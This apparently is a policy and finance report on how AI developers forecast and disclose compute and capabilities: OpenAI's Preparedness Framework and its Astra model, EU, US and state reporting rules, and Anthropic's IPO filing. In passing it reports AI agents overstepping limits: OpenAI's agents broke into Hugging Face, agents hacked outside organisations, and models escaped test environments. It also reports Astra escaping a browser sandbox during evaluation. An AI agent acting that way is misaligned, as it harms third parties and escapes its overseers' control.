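Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. It hadn't specified them when it published the current version in April 2025. In August, it partially halted development by pausing work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI had separately paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke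 into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it considered the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. A company that has to stop only once it is sure has no safety margin, though OpenAI could argue that the rule about halting didn't apply in early August, when it had only a suspicion. Under the Framework's wording, OpenAI should have written the Critical standard while its models were still at the High level.

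An earlier test might not have settled the matter anyway. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. It built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Those flaws became public between June and August, so OpenAI could not have run this test in February. On this version, Astra did far better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

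OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use. For the most serious alerts from its monitoring system, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is much faster than any testing schedule, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. A compute forecast made before August would have left out most of that increase. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

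### Who updates what

Outside evaluators have not yet settled into a schedule. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees'. Companies have so far published most of their figures on research automation when they chose to, so outsiders cannot tell from a gap in the series whether the numbers have changed.

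| What | Who | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Anthropic | No fixed interval; five versions between February and July 2026 |
| Safety policy | OpenAI | No fixed interval; version 2 in April 2025, revision announced in August 2026 |
| Safety policy | Google DeepMind | First version in May 2024; revised in February and September 2025 |
| Risk report | Anthropic | Every three to six months, with analyses of single models in between if needed |
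| Safety results for a model | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | With major releases |
| Research-automation figures | OpenAI | September and November 2026 |
| Research-automation figures | Anthropic | One-off snapshot, September 2026 |
| Outside assessment of research speed at Anthropic | METR | One-off, October 2026 |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | METR | After individual reports |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Pilot, November 2026 |
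| Share prospectus | Anthropic | Amended as facts change; second amendment on 10 November 2026 |

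## What must developers tell regulators about compute and expected capabilities?

Developers choose when to do most of their forecasting and testing, but some governments now require them to report parts of it. The EU's AI Act can require a developer to report a forecast of training compute, but not of capability, before training begins. Developers that follow a voluntary EU code also estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require current risk assessments but not forecasts.

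### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are mainly models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure those abilities before training, so Article 51 of the Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) uses compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

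Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition means that providers have to forecast their compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that providers allocate compute before a large training run starts, so they should estimate the total by then. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks begin, and if it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for as long as it develops the model.

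The notification must give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the company calculated it. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential. The public is entitled only to a list of the models with systemic risk, and that list is also subject to commercial confidentiality.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $67 billion, roughly Anthropic's yearly rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

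### One planned run

Suppose that on 1 March a developer settles its plan for a model it wants to release in Europe on 1 September. It generally has to count all the compute that will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Stage | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 100 billion active parameters × 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating private training data with an older model | 2 × 200 billion active parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
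| Reinforcement learning | The developer's budget | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 11.2 × 10²⁴ |

The second row has a factor of 2 instead of the first row's 6 because generating text takes only a forward pass. Pretraining compute alone is below the threshold, but the total is above it. The developer therefore has until 15 March to notify the Commission, and it would report 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training starts in April, the notification is due before training begins.

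If the original plan had no reinforcement learning, the estimate would be 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer would have nothing to report. If it then decided on 10 June to add the reinforcement learning, it would have until 24 June to notify the Commission, even if the model wouldn't cross the threshold until August.

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the true figure behind an estimate of 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore follow the guidelines and slightly exceed the threshold without knowing it. An error of that size matters only for models near the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so no permitted error would have put its estimate below the threshold.

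By 15 March, the Commission would know how much compute the developer planned to use and how it estimated that amount. The guidelines don't list the dates of the run, the model's expected capability or its planned release date among the contents of a notification. Belfield's proposal would add the run dates and the expected capability.

### Forecasting capability to win an exemption

A developer has to disclose much more if it wants the Commission to accept that its model crosses the threshold but poses no systemic risk. It should then report the capabilities it has measured or anticipates, including "forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)", so developers' methods for predicting benchmark scores have a direct legal use. The guidelines also strongly advise it to supply other relevant details, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training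 techniques.

It also gives developers a reason to forecast low scores. The guidelines limit the benefit of doing so. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Planned safeguards don't count as a reason for an exemption. If the Commission grants an exemption and the facts then change substantially, for instance because the model turns out much stronger than forecast, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

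A developer that expects to have the world's best model has no plausible case for an exemption, so it has no reason to send a capability forecast to support one. Under this procedure, the Commission will mostly receive forecasts for models that aren't at the frontier.

### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap by giving developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Developers that sign it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any to cover general-purpose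 models.

Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, three kinds of forward-looking information.

- **Dates for higher risk tiers.** For each major risk, a developer defines tiers, mainly by capability, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to come with its assumptions and uncertainties.
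- **A six-month outlook.** Before releasing a model, the developer describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. It also describes how later models may differ in capability and behaviour.
- **A twelve-month review.** At least once a year, the developer checks whether its safety framework suits the way it expects to develop and use models over the following 12 months.

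The estimated dates for reaching higher tiers are the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a capability forecast. If OpenAI had estimated in February 2026 when it would move from High to Critical in cybersecurity, the AI Office could have checked the estimate's accuracy by September, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

In the example run, a signatory that notified the Commission on 15 March would have to finalise its framework by 12 April. The AI Office would receive an unredacted copy, including the estimated dates, within five business days, and the six-month outlook before the release in September.

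The Code lets each company define its own tiers, so one company's estimate for its next tier may describe a much smaller advance than another's. The Code also states that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change, so an estimated date is a forecast rather than a commitment. This is sensible, because developers would give vaguer dates if they had to answer for every miss. But the Code's text on these estimates doesn't require companies to publish a score for their past ones, only to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set a safety margin.

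The AI Office also needs people who can judge the estimates. In a 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow frontier developments and assess what they meant for its work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit.

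The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

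By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation has raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. These doubts have a basis in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. The Commission, however, considers that a model's life begins with its large pretraining run.

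The Commission's reading works well for a model the developer intends to sell in Europe. It is much less clear what a developer must tell the Commission about a model it never plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Such models may do much of the work of building later models, so this could become a serious gap.

Even a perfect notification wouldn't have warned the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, because it would have included a compute figure but not what OpenAI's agents were doing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

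EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The consolidated text of 27 July still includes the two-week notification rule.

### The American rule that never took effect

The United States came close to requiring regular forecasts of large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report their planned and current training, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests.

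The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed the European Commission gives for them. At half its peak speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a quarterly report. A company would have had to notify the department of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, whether already under way or planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying. It hadn't finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

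The proposal was better than the EU's rule in that companies would have had to report large training runs even for models they meant to use only internally. Quarterly reports would also have shown the government how plans changed, whereas EU developers notify once per model. However, the central forecast was still about compute.

### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws that followed ask about risk more than plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties:

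- They must publish a safety framework and review it every year.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of its catastrophic risks.
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is due every three months, unless the developer tells the Office of another reasonable schedule.
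- They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. To assess this risk, a developer has to predict what its present models might do, but SB 53 does not require it to tell the state how large its next training run will be or what its next model will be able to do. The developer does have to forecast its compute to find out whether the law applies, because the definition covers compute that it "intends to use", but it doesn't have to send that forecast to anyone.

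The summaries of internal use are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't compare one quarter's summary with the next. They are still useful to the state because they cover models that customers may never see.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include some forecasts. For example, a statement would probably be misleading if a developer told the public that none of its models would be able to help make a biological weapon for at least a year, while its own staff expected one to be able to within three months. A forecast that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith should be safe even if it turns out wrong, because the law exempts such statements. A cautious company might still publish fewer forecasts.

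The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a developer with annual revenue of $67 billion, that is about eight minutes of revenue, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with over $500 million in revenue. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may make a developer's account of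 its current practices more reliable, but won't tell the state what the developer expects to build next.

| Rule | What the developer reports | When | Forecast or present assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing | Forecast of compute |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Dates for higher risk tiers; six-month outlook | After notification; before release | Forecast of capability |
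| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Runs above 10²⁶ operations and large clusters | Every quarter | Forecast of compute, never in force |
| California SB 53 | Risk from internal use; incidents | Every three months; within 15 days | Present assessment |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; incidents | From 2027; within 72 hours | Present assessment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | From 2027; audits from 2028 | Present assessment |

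### OpenAI's proposal for public tracking

OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Developers currently choose when to publish figures on this progress. If the law set a schedule, the public could draw conclusions from a developer's failure to publish a figure.

A reporting schedule alone wouldn't be enough, because the companies' current figures aren't comparable. A regulator would have to write a common definition and update it as the work changed. If high figures led to new restrictions, companies would also have a reason to understate them, and could do so most easily where their own models supply the ratings.

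Public tracking would produce measurements rather than forecasts, but outsiders could extrapolate from them. The main objection is that rivals could do the same and speed up in response, as Charnock and colleagues fear. As a compromise, developers could give regulators the current figures in confidence and publish them a few months later.

### Amodei's November plan

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes a plan that goes well beyond reporting. It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for the leading developers and place evaluators inside their organizations. The plan would also let the government block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

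To decide whether to block a training run before it starts, regulators would need a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and forecasts of particular abilities are still unreliable. Regulators who relied on them would sometimes block harmless runs and allow dangerous ones. They could more easily decide whether to stop a run already under way, because developers can test intermediate versions of the model.

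The waiting period doesn't have this problem, because it begins once the stronger model exists. But the law would have to define "much stronger". Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 covers more than six points on its index, so if the threshold were a gain of five points, whether the rule applied would sometimes depend on measurement error. The wait would also be too short for safety research to catch up, though it would give evaluators time to examine one model. At the latest rate, METR's time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 during a wait of 60 to 90 days.

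Some of this isn't new, since the EU's Code already provides for outside evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, made the same point about Amodei's earlier call, in September, for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Much of what he asked for had been law in Europe since August 2025. The power to block a training run before it starts and the fixed waiting period would be bigger changes.

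David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by supporting requirements that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. The charge is more convincing against an approval requirement than against a waiting period. If every new developer needed government approval to train, established companies with legal teams and friendly relations with officials would have an advantage. A waiting period would mostly slow the leading developers, which currently include Anthropic.

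The objection that these rules burden developers is weakest for simple reporting. The Commerce Department estimated 5,000 hours for up to 15 companies, or about 330 hours each, which costs very little compared with a training run large enough to require a report. The state laws also apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Government staff are in shorter supply, as the Commission's unit of 36 people shows.

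Security is a better reason to limit what developers report. A government database of training plans, unreleased capabilities and known weaknesses would be an obvious target for foreign spies. A compute total to two significant figures would be of little use to them, but a description of a new training method or of how a model evaded its safeguards could be very useful. Regulators could inspect the most sensitive material at the company and keep only their conclusions.

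### How well does compute work as a trigger?

A compute threshold can trigger reporting before training starts, because developers already know roughly how much compute they will use. Capability tests can't give regulators that much notice. Compute is also easier to check than a capability forecast, because chip purchases and electricity use leave records.

The compute threshold's relation to capability keeps changing. EU lawmakers agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year. To keep pace with those models, the threshold would have had to rise about 90-fold in three years, to roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It hasn't risen, so it covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Code's drafters had assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds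 of models will be above the threshold within a few years.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's lead drafters, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk moved down the list. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

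Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. The central estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, by 2026 a model trained with about 5 × 10²² FLOP could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then fall below even the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The true rate is very uncertain, but the effect would matter unless the rate is close to the bottom of their range.

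Whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on which risk it is worried about. The EU defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models use more compute. If the worry is a fixed danger, such as practical help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the compute needed to reach that danger falls every year.

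Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Both the EU and California count it toward their compute thresholds, so developers can't avoid the thresholds by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than a FLOP of pretraining, and developers often decide on it late. A model could gain most of its new abilities just below a threshold and then cross it with a minor update. Letting a model reason for longer in use can also improve its answers without adding to its training compute. LexisNexis puts OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and Mistral's Large 2, which isn't one, on the same side of the EU's threshold.

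Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, leaves a bigger gap because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters trains on 12 trillion tokens, all generated by a model with 200 billion active parameters. Training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes 4.8 × 10²⁴, so the total is 8.4 × 10²⁴. The smaller model stays under the threshold even if the larger one took 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

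The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists. Unless the Commission adds other criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify. The Commission should use its power under the Act to add benchmarks. Developers could then be required to give early notice of any planned run above a rising compute threshold, and to give notice after a strong test result if a model reached the same level with less compute.

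The American states base their requirements on both compute and revenue. This spares small companies, but it would also spare a startup that had raised billions of dollars and trained one of the world's largest models but not yet sold anything. In California, such a company would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to send the state a summary of the risks from using the model internally.

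## What do developers tell investors about compute and capabilities?

Regulators mostly ask AI developers about risk, while investors want to know whether a company will earn back what it spends on compute. The information investors get is therefore mostly financial. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it described its compute contracts in great detail but disclosed much less about how capable its next models will be. US securities law helps explain the difference.

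### From private meetings to public filings

A company that raises money privately can show investors its projections in confidence. It must not deceive investors, but it doesn't have to publish the projections, so the public learns of them mainly through press reports.

A company has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Most American companies use Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but they don't vouch for the figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that its contents are "not complete and may be changed" and that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 and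 10 November.

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 on 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The IPO was the largest on record.

Once listed, a company publishes quarterly and annual reports, and its executives answer analysts' questions on earnings calls. Investors can judge forecasts better from a series of reports than from a single prospectus, because they can compare what managers expected with what happened.

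OpenAI has not reached that stage. It submitted a confidential S-1 in June 2026 without deciding when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By November, it did not plan to go public until 2027, according to Ortutay. A company can keep a draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so OpenAI's accounts and contracts may stay private until shortly before the sale. Anthropic's filing was public for 23 days before the company set its share price.

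### Why a prospectus contains few forecasts

Securities law mostly concerns material information. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988 it added that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. By that standard, even a 10% chance that a developer's next model would double its revenue is probably material.

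However, a company has to publish material information only if a specific rule requires it or if leaving it out would make the company's other statements misleading. The rules are much more specific about contracts than about technology. A company must describe its material cash requirements from known contracts, and accounting standards require figures for leases and firm purchase obligations. The company must also describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results, but no rule specifically requires an AI developer to disclose the training compute or expected benchmark scores of its next model.

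A prospectus also has to include risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. Companies have a strong legal incentive to list every serious danger, and they don't have to give probabilities. A risk factor therefore usually shows that something could happen but not how likely it is. A company can still mislead investors with a risk factor, for example by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

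In securities law, a company's statement about its expected future is a forward-looking statement. Since 1995, a "safe harbour" has protected listed companies from private lawsuits over many such statements that turn out wrong. The protection applies if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors suing can't prove that the company knew the statement was false.

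Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour. The usual justification is that a company selling shares for the first time has a strong reason to exaggerate and no history of public reports that investors can check its forecasts against. The company is also liable for any material misstatement in its registration statement, even an innocent one. Courts give some protection to sincere opinions and to forecasts with specific warnings. But a company that predicted its 2028 revenue in a prospectus and missed by a wide margin could still expect to be sued, so most companies leave such numbers out.

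Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour can cover forecasts it makes on earnings calls. The company may therefore give investors more numerical forecasts in 2027 than it did in its prospectus.

### What Anthropic earned and spent

The table combines several accounts of the filing. Revenue and operating results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The compute costs for the second and third quarters come from Forlini and from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The first-quarter compute cost, about $3.4 billion, is an estimate. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, and the estimate is that amount minus the second-quarter cost.

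| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | $1.40 | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.07 | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | Loss of $0.6 billion |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The ratio then tripled in two quarters because revenue grew much faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already ordered.

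Anthropic's operating result fell to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because the company had ordered too little compute in advance. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, on compute under short-term commitments, and wrote that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If it cost twice as much, ordering the same capacity in advance would have saved $2.5 billion and turned the loss into a profit of about $1.9 billion. Anthropic also attributed the fall to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

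The $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research in the first half of the year can't all be compute, because Anthropic's total compute spending was 55% of first-half revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If $2.4 billion of the $9.0 billion went to serving customers, about 73% of compute spending went to research.

### Who Anthropic has promised to pay

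The filing names the suppliers and terms of Anthropic's largest compute arrangements.

| Arrangement | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon's cloud | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft's cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
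| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Data centres set up for Anthropic | $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Not specified in press accounts |
| Google-designed chips (TPUs) | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

The minimums for Google and Amazon are a form of take-or-pay. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services over the contract, it would still have to pay the remaining $30 billion, subject to some exceptions.

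The SpaceX deals are much more flexible. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the headline amount.

Anthropic's later amendment, as reported by EconoTimes, breaks down all the company's obligations by period. About $71 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and another $381 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year on average. The remaining $449 billion is due from 2031 to 2045, about $30 billion a year.

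Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and its own share of the IPO brought in about $79 billion before fees. If it had no other costs, that money would pay for its committed compute for a little over two years without using any revenue. After that, Anthropic would depend on customers to pay for it. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", Anthropic wrote in the filing, as Kahn reports.

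Anthropic can also draw on money from its suppliers. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing through 2030 and Amazon up to $15 billion. But Google can defer part of its financing if Anthropic's revenue falls below agreed targets, according to Zinner, so the money may be harder to get just when Anthropic needs it. Amazon releases its financing $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

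### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left the totals blank in the table of obligations in its October filing, so journalists and analysts added up the contracts described in the text. They didn't all include the same contracts, and within a few days they had published at least four different totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, plus the TPU estimate |
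| $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases; the higher figure adds leases of chips |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | An approximate total for all compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's first amendment | All signed purchase commitments and leases, including leases that haven't started, but not the TPU estimate |

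Some of these figures can be reconstructed. Kahn counts $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which is exactly the sum of the October minimums for Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon and Microsoft and the maximum for SpaceX. The rest of the $475 billion includes contracts with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. Adding the $125.2 billion of rent and the top of the TPU estimate gives $750.2 billion, which is probably how Kahn reached the higher figure.

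Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion and Forlini's $417 billion count different things. Forlini includes the TPU estimate, which Anthropic leaves out because the contracts don't fix the dollar amounts. Anthropic's total must therefore include at least $478 billion that Forlini's doesn't. Some of that is probably leases, and some may come from deals signed or enlarged in October. For example, the minimum for Google rose by $6.8 billion between the two versions of the filing.

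According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is for arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that won't begin until certain conditions are met. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments. Anthropic is therefore most firmly bound to pay about $682 billion, but may pay about $1.05 trillion to $1.07 trillion under everything it has arranged.

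The $895.4 billion also can't be fully divided by supplier. The minimums for the three clouds total $276.2 billion. If Anthropic counted the SpaceX deals and the $125.2 billion of rent in full, about $374 billion remains, which press accounts describe in much less detail than the cloud minimums.

### Why a commitment is not a forecast of use

Investors shouldn't read a commitment as a forecast. Anthropic's average yearly committed payments fall by about three-quarters after 2030, but the company is very unlikely to expect its need for compute to fall that much. The filing covers only signed contracts, and companies sign fewer of these for distant years. Several of Anthropic's large contracts end between 2029 and 2033, and it hasn't yet signed replacements.

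Actual use can also differ from commitments in the near term. Anthropic can pay for capacity it doesn't use, cancel some of its contracts or rent more at short notice. In the third quarter, it spent so much on short-term rentals that a forecast based only on its long-term contracts would have missed about half its compute bill.

An investor trying to infer Anthropic's forecast from the size of its orders would first need to know how cautiously it orders. In December 2025, Amodei said that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, later said that it aims towards the top of its range. These statements may be compatible, since a company can limit its orders to what it could afford in a bad year while hoping for a good one. But a $900 billion obligation would imply a much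 higher central forecast if it were based on a pessimistic scenario than if it were based on an optimistic one.

Suppliers can also cause a gap between commitments and use. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned. If Microsoft delivered late to Anthropic, Anthropic might end up using less compute than planned in a year when it wanted more.

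### Future models and research automation in the filing

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to go beyond answering questions and writing code, and to become millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. This is an aim rather than a forecast, so an investor can't tell from it when such a system would be ready or how often it would succeed.

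Research automation gets more attention because, as Mowshowitz notes, it is central to the business plan. Anthropic also reports how much of its code Claude writes, but those figures measure present work.

The most specific statement about future capability was Anthropic's warning, added to its risk factors on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Fifteen days after a filing that did not include this warning, another filing reported that Anthropic had met the threshold.

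The warning was a real forecast, and it came true within eight days, but it was of little use for valuing the company. Anthropic didn't disclose the estimates behind the warning, and it had defined the threshold to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Faster progress could raise revenue by producing better models, or delay it if Anthropic had to hold a model back. Investors who compared the versions of the filing at least learned that the company's view of its own research had changed. The new compute total, which rose by only 0.6% between the two amendments, would not have shown them this.

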